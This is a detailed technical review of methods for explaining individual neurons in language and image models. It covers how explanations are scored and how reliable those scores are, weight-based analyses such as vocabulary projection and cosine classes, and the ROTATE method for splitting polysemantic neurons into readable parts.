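In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scoring methods themselves. They treat each method as a comparison between a list of the neuron's activations on every input and a list of labels for whether each input fits the explanation. Their example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

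| Explanation | Share of firing images that fit it | Share of fitting images that fire | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many human studies look only at images that activate the neuron, which measures the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Looking only at images that fit the explanation measures the second column, where "dog" scores as well as "pet". Only "pet" gets a perfect score on overlap, which is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

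They turned this into two tests. One randomly deletes half of a correct explanation's labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. The other adds wrong labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They tried 18 measures on image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only five passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines the table's first two columns) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

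Top-and-random correlation failed because it dropped for only 60% of real neurons when the explanation became too broad, while ordinary correlation dropped for 99.9%. The random sample often contains none of the texts that the broader explanation labels wrongly. If a neuron fires on one text in 1,000, doubling the number of texts that fit the explanation adds wrong labels to about one in 1,000 of the other texts. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 random texts in each test, so the chance of including even one wrong label is about 2.5%. In the other 97.5% of cases, the score stays the same, although half of the texts that now fit the explanation don't activate the neuron.

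This applies directly to OpenAI's scores and to those of Choi and colleagues, who used only five random excerpts. It may also explain why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had earlier found relatively low F1 scores for OpenAI explanations with very high simulation scores.

Ordinary correlation also did best at picking out correct explanations of neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's last layer. It scored 0.88 and top-and-random correlation scored 0.66, on a scale where 1 means every correct pairing of neuron and explanation ranks above every incorrect one.

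The obvious remedy is to score on a uniform sample of text, but this is expensive when a neuron's triggers are rare. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted people to judge explanations of neurons in image models across the whole range of activations. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and explanation. Instead, they showed people more of the images that strongly activate the neuron and that a cheap automatic classifier rates as likely to fit the explanation. They then weighted each image to cancel this over-sampling, so that the result estimates the correlation over the full collection.

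Human error was a second problem, as their raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image out of 100, a rater with that error rate reports it wrongly in about 15 images for every correct report. They therefore used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings, starting from either an assumption that the concept is rare or the classifier's estimate. The total saving was given as about 150-fold in the 2025 version, but as about 40-fold in *Beyond Top Activations*, the version Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2026. The best explanations in their comparison were weighted combinations of several concepts. They tested only image models, mainly the later layers, so the ranking may not hold for neurons in language models.

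### How much depends on the draw

Even a sound measure is of limited use if its results vary each time it is applied. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent scores were for about 250 sparse autoencoder features from each of two language models. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and scored the features by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

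They report the proportion of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score whatever else changes, and a value near zero means the score depends almost entirely on things other than the feature. When they only rephrased the explanations, the value for simulation scores was 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other. When they drew different examples, it was effectively zero (−0.02 and −0.05). The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

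The average scores do not show this instability. In the smaller model, the average simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four corpora, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. Which examples were drawn accounted for 59% of the variation in that model's simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable measure overall, and fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

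These results are for learned features, and neuron scores may be steadier. When Choi and colleagues scored the descriptions of 100 neurons on a second set of held-out excerpts, the two sets of scores were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average. But they kept each description fixed and used the top 20 excerpts both times, which reduces random variation. Someone who picks a single neuron for its high score would still do well to score it again on new text.

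### Scoring without reading the explanation

The scoring data can also reveal the correct answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for rules that score well without using the explanation. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for one set of GPT-2 Small features use 17-token excerpts, cut so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle. The middle token is therefore nearly always marked in the activating excerpts and rarely in the others.

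A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations and 0.5 for guessing. The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. Another rule, which only counts the marks, requires less guesswork in the reconstruction and reached 0.969.

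Chen also found that delphi, the software released with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scores explanations partly on text that was not held out. The program restarts its random number generator at the same point, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

Chen used 400 neurons from OpenAI's original release. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first, so one can predict 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else. This rule scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. With the same approach, predicting 1 throughout the first of the two excerpts about months and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.28, without any information about which tokens matter.

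GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule. But the result shows that a pooled correlation mixes the skill of telling which excerpts activate the neuron more with the skill of telling which tokens within an excerpt do. Chen recommends reporting a separate score for the second skill, along with the best score any rule can reach without the explanation.

A simple control is to swap the explanations between neurons. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations of the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers, and it scored 0.197. It scored 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled, so the explanations contain information about their neurons. Chen also found no evidence that the flaws in the data change which features rank highest. For 49 learned features, Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts than on excerpts cut at random positions,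 but the two sets gave similar rankings. The test was small and could have missed a partial reordering.

### Triggers without mechanisms or effects

An explanation could pass all the trigger tests and still leave out the neuron's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Later layers might use its output to predict that the next word needs a capital letter, or to help count sentences. "Fires on full stops" would get the same simulation score in either case, because the calculation uses only the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's most confident explanations by intervention and found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

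A high score doesn't show what causes the neuron to fire, either. The toy neuron from the beginning responds to B and gives D a weight of zero, but D accompanies every B. If the scoring text contains no A, and D never appears without B, the explanation "fires on D" gets a perfect score of 1. On text where D appears alone, the neuron stays at zero and the explanation is wrong every time. This mistake is visible in the input weights but not in held-out excerpts from the same corpus.

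## What can be read from a neuron's weights without running the model?

A neuron's weights stay the same whatever text the model processes. Reading them requires no corpus, so sampling can't leave out rare behaviour. If a neuron's input weights align with Finnish words, a researcher can find that alignment even if all of their texts are in English.

This kind of analysis can also cover every neuron quickly. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of all neurons in less than a minute per model, but took about 25 hours to store the top-activating examples for OLMo-7B.

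A weight vector is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so interpreting it requires comparing it with other vectors in the model, such as token vectors, the weights of other neurons, or the same neuron's other weights. The comparison is either a dot product or a cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

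### Tokens that a neuron promotes or suppresses

Vocabulary projection of the output weights takes the dot product with every token's unembedding vector. For token t:

z(t) = w_out · u(t)

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the neuron's output vector is (2, −1). Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "cat", (1, 1) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "the". The projections are 2, 1 and −1. If the neuron is in the last layer and its activation is 3, it adds 6 to the logit for "cat" and 3 to the logit for "dog", and subtracts 3 from the logit for "the", ignoring normalisation. An activation of −3, which is possible in a gated neuron, reverses the sign of each change. Only the differences between the changes matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

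In a real model, researchers sort the whole vocabulary by this number and look at both ends of the list. Someone still has to judge whether the tokens at the top belong together, which is slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that the shape of the distribution already says a lot. They used three standard measures, where μ is the average projection and s the standard deviation:

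variance = average of (z − μ)²

skew = average of ((z − μ)/s)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/s)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from all the others, and skew shows on which side they lie. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the three roles that Gurnee and colleagues defined would look like this:

| Projections | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 1, nine at 0 | 0.09 | 2.67 | 8.1 | Prediction |
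| One token at −1, nine at 0 | 0.09 | −2.67 | 8.1 | Suppression |
| Five tokens at 1, five at −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |

A prediction neuron promotes a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron suppresses a small set. Both leave the rest almost unchanged. A partition neuron shifts most of the vocabulary, some of it up and some down. In GPT-2 Medium, one prediction neuron promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years, and one suppression neuron suppresses tokens that contain an opening bracket. One partition neuron in the same model promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't, so it affects whether the next token starts a new word.

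Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, and suppression neurons largely replace them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which might have produced the pattern, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models that have separate matrices and got largely the same results.

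A suppression neuron's output weights don't show when it fires. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress, so a neuron that makes years less likely is most active just before years. They suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several such neurons together give the model a better-calibrated estimate. Someone who saw only the top-activating examples could easily conclude that the neuron predicts years.

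### How many neurons have such a role

The figure of 1–5% sometimes given for these roles is actually the proportion of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues call universal, meaning that models trained from other random initializations contain a neuron that fires on much the same text. The proportion was 1.2% in GPT-2 Medium and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers had one of the three roles, but other neurons can have these roles too.

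Gerstner and Schütze counted 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons in OLMo-7B. Another six neurons, split between two rarer roles, bring the total to 2,735 of 352,256, or 0.8%. This total depends heavily on the cutoffs, because the researchers fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance and then set the kurtosis threshold high enough that no neuron fell into two classes.

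They also had to guess which neurons predict and which suppress, because a gated neuron can add its output vector or subtract it. They assumed the activation is usually positive when the gate and input vectors point in similar directions and negative when the vectors point in opposite directions. They say this rule is not very trustworthy.

High kurtosis may also indicate that a neuron has a single meaning. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier research had linked to one concept each and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. The test is partly circular, because the concept neurons were already known for having readable projections. But the earlier research had also found that ablating them made the model worse at producing information about their concepts,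 so the readable projections correspond to something the model uses. Avrahamy and colleagues then split low-kurtosis weight vectors into components with higher kurtosis.

### Tokens that a neuron responds to

Projecting the input and gate weights works the same way, but which token vectors to use depends on the layer. In the first layers, the residual stream is still close to the current token's embedding, so the embedding matrix is the natural choice. In later layers, it is closer to a provisional prediction of the next token, so the unembedding matrix is more suitable.

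If "review" is the top word with the embedding matrix, the neuron responds to the word "review" in the text. If it is the top word with the unembedding matrix, the neuron responds when the model is already starting to predict "review" as the next word, which can happen even if the text never mentions a review. Gerstner and Schütze tried both matrices on a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that fires on "Egypt". The embedding matrix gave "Egypt", the neuron's trigger, for all three of its weight vectors. The unembedding matrix showed the neuron's effect, which they read as predicting "ian", as in "Egyptian".

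Gemma 2 2B has a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, so Avrahamy and colleagues projected weights from an early layer as well as a later one. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so they concentrated on layers 18 and 22 of its 32, where the residual stream lines up best with the unembedding matrix.

A gated neuron produces two lists of tokens, one for the gate and one for the input, and neither predicts the activation by itself. Suppose the gate vector is (1, 0), the input vector is (1, 2), and the residual stream contains nothing but the current token's embedding:

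| Token | Embedding | Gate product | Input product | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | (2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 7.0 |
| met | (2, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | (−1, 3) | −1 | 5 | −1.3 |

"March" and "met" tie for first on the gate's list, but the neuron does not fire on "met". "The" comes first on the input list, but the gate is nearly closed for it, and the activation is small and negative. Avrahamy and colleagues projected only the gate vector to study triggers, reasoning that the gate's output is mostly positive. This simplifies the analysis but leaves out half of what determines the activation.

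### Connections between neurons

For most neurons, the direct effect on the logits is only a small part of the total effect. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) examined every neuron in three ungated models of 405 million parameters. About one neuron in twelve, when it fired, moved the logits by at least a quarter of the gap between the two most likely tokens. Five in six of these neurons were in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the others act mainly through neurons in later layers. The logit cutoff is arbitrary, but Gurnee and colleagues also found that prediction and suppression neurons are concentrated at the end of the model.

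One can calculate how strongly an earlier neuron i affects a later neuron j from their weights:

connection(i, j) = w_out(i) · w_in(j)

The connection from neuron i to neuron j is the amount that neuron i adds to neuron j's input product for each unit of its own activation. If w_out(i) is (1, 2, 0) and w_in(j) is (3, −1, 5), the connection is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. An activation of 4 in neuron i then raises neuron j's input product by 4, ignoring the rescaling by layer normalisation.

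If neuron j is gated, neuron i also connects to it through its gate vector. If that vector is (−1, 0.25, 2), the connection is −0.5 and lowers the gate product by 2. If the input and gate products were both 1 beforehand, neuron j's activation changes from 0.73 to −1.34. The positive connection to the input weights makes the activation more negative, because the connection through the gate vector has made the gate's value negative.

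*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) reports that most of these dot products are close to zero, which leaves fewer connections to examine. To rank the rest, the paper multiplies the size of each connection by how much the earlier neuron's activation varies across texts. A connection of 0.6 from a neuron whose activation varies by 0.1 therefore ranks below a connection of 0.2 from one that varies by 1. Measuring this variation requires running the model, so the final ranking is not based on weights alone.

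The number of connections is itself a problem, because training can't set each one independently. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, which makes about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, more than ten times the number of weights in the model. Some connections must therefore be by-products of others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such interference weights a central obstacle to describing a model's connections in general, rather than for one example.

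The same calculation works for the connections from neurons to attention heads, the units within an attention layer. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, which determines where it attends. It then copies information from those positions through its value weights. Heads often attend almost entirely to a marker at the start of the text. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the output from that marker is about 1/19 of the average output from other tokens, so attending to the marker practically switches the head off.

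Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this switch. They passed each neuron's output vector through a head's query weights and took the dot product with the marker's key vector. A high score means the neuron should make the head attend to the marker more. They tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. When they removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew, as expected from the weights.

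*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies the idea to five induction heads in GPT-2, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. It ranks the neurons by their connections to these heads and then sets the highest-ranked ones to their average activation. This removed less than 1% of the model's induction gain (its benefit from such repetition) for the top 100 neurons and 19.5% for the top 1,000, which are 2.7% of all neurons. Random sets of 1,000 neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. The ranking therefore picks out neurons that matter to these heads, but the influence is spread over hundreds of them, too many for a short list of connections to describe.

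### Weights as pictures in image models

Connection strengths were easier to interpret in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, the network from the experiments with human participants. InceptionV1 is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small set of weights at every place in the image. A connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of numbers, for example five by five, with one weight for each relative position. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain that the weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array. Picking one neuron in each layer selects this two-dimensional grid, which can be displayed as a picture.

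Some of these pictures are easy to recognise. A neuron that detects curves receives connections from simpler curve detectors in the layer before it. When an earlier detector responds to the same orientation as the later neuron, the positive weights between them form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore detects a longer curve from short pieces of curve along it. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. A car neuron has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its grid and from wheel detectors in the lower part.

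Olah and colleagues already had much other evidence that the curve detectors detect curves, including the photographs that activate them most. They used the weights to look for a second cause of firing that the photographs might have missed. They saw no sign of one, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a stronger test, in which researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following the method they had read from InceptionV1. The new neurons responded to curves of various sizes and orientations roughly as the originals did.

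Weights in a convolutional layer are easier to interpret because they have a spatial layout, so a reader can recognise an arrangement such as a wheel below a window. A connection between two MLP neurons in a language model is one number, or two if the later neuron is gated, and has no spatial pattern to recognise. Image networks also contain many copies of the same feature in different orientations, with matching weights between them. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes this pattern. A reader who can explain the weights for one curve detector can check that explanation on the rotated versions.

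Even in image models, these accounts relied partly on running the model. A grid of weights can show that neuron 12 excites neuron 40 from below, but not that neuron 12 detects wheels. Voss and colleagues got such labels mostly from synthetic images that strongly activate the neurons, and they compare the labels to variable names in a computer program. In a language model, one could instead label the earlier neuron by vocabulary projection, without running the model, if its projection is readable.

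Many of the InceptionV1 pictures also leave out a nonlinearity. To make them, the researchers multiplied the weights on both sides of a narrow intermediate layer and ignored the ReLU between them. Voss and colleagues warn that this can hide real connections if one neuron excites another in some contexts and inhibits it in others, because the two effects cancel in the product.

### Strengthening or removing what a neuron detects

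In a plain neuron, the cosine between the input and output weights also shows whether firing raises or lowers the residual stream's component along the input direction. Suppose the input vector is (1, 0), the output vector is (−0.8, 0.6), and the residual stream is (2, 1). With no bias, the activation is 2, and the neuron changes the stream to (0.4, 2.2). The cosine is −0.8, and the component along the input direction falls from 2 to 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 would have raised it to 3.6.

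The neuron in this example also adds 1.2 in a new direction, as real neurons do. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine is almost never above about 0.8 or below about −0.8, so neurons rarely just amplify or erase what they respond to.

For gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze use two cosines, one between the input and output weights and the other between the gate and output weights. They ignore the sign of the second cosine because, like the sign of a gated neuron's activation, it means nothing by itself. With a threshold of 0.5, the two cosines give six classes. The last column shows each class's share of OLMo-7B's neurons, calculated from Gerstner and Schütze's counts.

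| Class | Input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine, ignoring sign | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

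The running example is the direction for predicting the word "review". If all three vectors lie along this direction, the neuron fires when the model already tends to predict "review", and either strengthens that tendency (enrichment) or weakens it (depletion).

In the conditional classes, the gate responds to something else, such as whether a verb is likely to come next. When a verb is likely, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens any existing tendency towards or away from "review", while a conditional depletion neuron weakens that tendency.

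In a proportional change neuron, for example, the gate and output vectors could both lie along the direction for "review", while the input vector responds to whether a verb is expected. The neuron then fires when "review" is likely, and makes it more likely if a verb is expected and less likely if not. An orthogonal output neuron adds something different from what its gate and input vectors respond to.

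At the threshold cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input direction, so a neuron in an enrichment class may mostly add something new. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that responds to "Ireland" and adds "Dublin". The threshold is still far above chance, since two random vectors of 4,096 entries, the length in OLMo-7B, typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Many neurons in the orthogonal class have cosines well away from zero but miss the threshold.

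### Differences between layers and models

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all 12, the median cosine between input and output weights was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Enrichment is most common in the early-middle layers and is nearly always conditional. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal class, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of them are conditional enrichment neurons. In late layers, fewer neurons fall outside the orthogonal class, and many of those that do are depletion or proportional change neurons.

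Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle layers add information related to what the model has recognised, which earlier research described as a step in recalling facts. They suggest that the last layers then remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. Their explanation fits the pattern, but they had not yet tested it by ablation.

Plain models show a different pattern. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons in GPT-2 that fire most often have nearly opposite input and output weights and are mostly in the first quarter of the layers. In the plain models that Oh and colleagues trained, about five neurons in six write against the direction that makes them fire. This tendency grows stronger until just before the middle of the model and is weaker in the second half.

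Oh and colleagues also tested whether the match between input and output weights could be a coincidence. They randomly re-paired the input and output vectors of a trained layer 999 times. A measure of how well the pairs fit was higher in the trained model than in every shuffled version. In another experiment, they shuffled the output vectors partway through training and then continued training. The output vectors moved towards fitting their new input vectors, which hardly changed. The opposition between input and output weights therefore comes from training, although Oh and colleagues don't know what purpose it serves.

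In models without gating, the weights are enough to tell whether a neuron strengthens or weakens what it responds to. Oh and colleagues compared the sign of this effect computed from the weights with the sign from averaging over real inputs, and the two agreed for 96–99% of neurons. They can disagree in gated models. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, which is gated, the weights suggest strengthening while the average over real inputs shows weakening.

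A gate that is usually slightly negative could explain this. With such a gate, a conditional enrichment neuron could weakly remove a direction on most tokens and still strengthen it on the few where the gate opens. Reading the weights would then give the correct effect for strong activations but the wrong average effect. Consistent with this explanation, Gerstner and Schütze report in *GLUScope* that the higher an OLMo-7B neuron's input–output cosine is, the less often its gate product is positive.

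### Double checking

In most gated neurons, the gate and input vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, yet Gerstner and Schütze often found the same concept in both. They call this double checking and explain it with three vectors. The gate vector (1, 0) and the input vector (0, 1) are at right angles, but (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If (1, 1) is the direction for "review", both vectors respond to "review", and the word can rank at the top of both vocabulary projections.

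Double checking makes the neuron more selective. The table compares it with a neuron whose gate and input vectors are both (1, 0):

| Residual stream | Activation if both vectors are (1, 0) | Activation if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, −2) | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first neuron has a large positive activation whenever the first entry is positive, which covers half of the plane. The double-checking neuron has one only when both entries are positive, which covers a quarter. But at (2, −2), it subtracts its output vector as strongly as it adds it at (2, 2).

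If such a neuron's output vector also points along (1, 1), then even though its gate and input vectors are at right angles, the output has a cosine of 0.71 with both, and the neuron counts as an enrichment neuron. Gerstner and Schütze label these cases "atypical", but they make up 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons in OLMo-7B. A cosine near zero between two weight vectors is poor evidence that they differ in meaning, so it helps to look at their vocabulary projections too.

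### Bilinear layers

The nonlinearity is what makes it hard to add up the effects of many neurons from their weights. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without it, so each neuron simply multiplies two dot products:

activation = (w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

With the vectors from the double-checking example, the activation is x₁ × x₂, the product of the two entries of the residual stream. One can rewrite this without any approximation:

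x₁x₂ = ½ × [(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ½ × [(x₁ − x₂)/√2]²

The first term measures how far the stream points along (1, 1), and the second measures how far it points along (1, −1). The neuron's activation therefore rises as the stream points further along the "review" direction, whether positively or negatively, and falls as it points further along the perpendicular direction. Neither of the neuron's own vectors shows this directly.

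The same works for a whole bilinear layer. The layer's total effect on any chosen output, such as one token's logit, is a sum of products like x₁x₂. Eigendecomposition turns that sum into a list of input directions, each with a number for how strongly it raises or lowers the output. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) uses this to split bilinear layers into features, and reports that the features were easier to interpret when training included added noise or weight decay, which keeps weights small. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) found that a few directions captured interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models.

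Pearce and colleagues also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with the usual kinds. But the decomposition is exact only for models that have such layers, and most current language models use SwiGLU. To analyse one of those this way, researchers would have to replace its MLP layers and retrain it, and would then be explaining a different model.

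## Can a neuron with several meanings be separated into readable parts?

A vocabulary projection is easy to read when the weight vector points towards one group of related tokens. But a polysemantic neuron's weight vector is roughly a sum of several directions, so projecting it adds up the token scores for all of those directions.

Suppose a neuron's weight vector is the sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1, one each for horses, taxes and violins. All token vectors have length 1. A token that lies exactly along one of these directions scores 1. A token that has a cosine of 0.5 with each direction scores 1.5, so it ranks higher even though it is a poor example of all three meanings. A real neuron may combine dozens of directions, and its top-activating examples can then consist of such mixed tokens.

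### Searching for sharper directions

Avrahamy and colleagues try to recover the separate directions with ROTATE, a method they released in April 2026. It relies on kurtosis (how far a few tokens stand out from the rest), which falls when meanings are mixed. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a projection that is 1 for ten related tokens and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of 98. If it is 1 for five such groups, the kurtosis drops to 18. As a vector combines more directions, its projection approaches a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Avrahamy and colleagues subtract 3, so a bell curve counts as zero.

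Models seem to learn sharp token lists during training. In OLMo 2 7B, the median kurtosis of the output weights is near zero before training and rises steeply early in training. By the end, it is highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers.

Given a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length that has a higher kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It does this by minimising a loss:

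loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's projection) + 1 − cosine(v, w)

The number λ sets how much kurtosis counts against similarity. With λ at 0.3, three candidates for v might compare like this:

| Candidate | Kurtosis | Cosine with w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| w itself | 1 | 1 | −0.21 |
| A sharper direction near w | 9 | 0.6 | −0.29 |
| A very sharp direction unrelated to w | 50 | 0 | −0.18 |

The second candidate has the lowest loss, so it is chosen. But the penalty for moving away from w is limited, so an unrelated direction with a kurtosis of 100 would have a lower loss than all three, at −0.38. A similar problem occurred in practice, when the search kept settling on "glitch tokens", tokens the model rarely saw in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude the known ones.

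To keep the length fixed, ROTATE produces v by reflecting w in a mirror at right angles to an adjustable vector h, an operation called a Householder transformation:

v = w − 2 × (h · w)/(h · h) × h

If w is (3, 4) and h is (−2, 4), then h · w is 10 and h · h is 20, so v is w − h, or (5, 0). Both w and v have length 5. This is a reflection rather than a rotation, but combining two reflections into a true rotation gave practically the same results.

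The search starts from a random h. In a space with thousands of dimensions, h is almost at right angles to the neuron's own vector w, so the reflection barely moves w. With 4,096 entries, v typically starts with a cosine of about 0.9995 with w, and the search then moves it towards something sharper. Starting so close to w probably does as much as the penalty to keep v nearby.

Each search finds one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. Searching again from another random start mostly finds the same channel, so after each search they mask the tokens that stand out most in the new channel, which excludes them from the kurtosis. In a test on 50 neurons, 20 searches accounted for 78% of the weight vector's length with masking and 19% without masking. The main experiments use 50 searches per vector. Repeating the whole procedure from different random starts produced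 largely the same channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matching pairs.

For example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B activates positively on code with comparisons and on text about plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate vector has one channel for "negative" and another for "until", and either can open the gate. The input vector also has channels for both, which determine the activation's sign. A positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", while a negative one promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

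Each channel stays tied to w, but its top tokens are mostly different from w's own. For 20 neurons in Gemma, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Tokens picked at random would have a similar median rank, about 128,000, which raises doubt about whether the channels belong to the neuron. Some channels may contain tokens that the neuron suppresses, which would also pull the median towards the middle. Even so, the token lists alone can't show that the channels belong to the neuron, so that evidence has to come from running the model.

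### Do the channels match the neuron's behaviour?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they took features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, and used the 15 that aligned best with each neuron's gate vector.

The faithfulness test evaluates one channel at a time. Given the channel's description, a language model writes 40 sentences that fit it and 40 unrelated ones. The channel passes if the neuron's average peak activation is significantly higher on the sentences that fit.

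The completeness test checks whether the channels together cover what makes the neuron fire. For each of 100 inputs taken from the neuron's 1,000 top-activating inputs, the test finds the channel that aligns best with the residual stream. A language model then receives the input with five descriptions, one of that channel and four of other neurons' channels, and picks the one that best explains the activation.

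| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, best autoencoder result | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, best autoencoder result | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
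| Completeness, random baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE's faithfulness ranges from 0.46 to 0.71, while the autoencoder features score between 0.33 and 0.49, depending on the layer and on how their descriptions were written. A simpler method treats the top 50 tokens of the raw projection as one meaning, the next 50 as another, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, this method had a faithfulness of only 0.10 and a completeness of 0.04, so the search for sharper directions finds something that the raw projection doesn't show.

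More than half of the channels in Gemma still failed the faithfulness test, even though the test is lenient. Its statistical threshold should pass only about 5% of channels that make no difference, but the random baseline passed 17–25% of the time.

Completeness has a different weakness. The correct description comes from whichever of the 50 channels aligns best with the input, while the four wrong ones are random. The correct description therefore tends to fit the text better than the random ones, even if the neuron makes little use of that channel. The autoencoder baseline has a similar advantage, but its description is chosen from 15 features instead of 50 channels.

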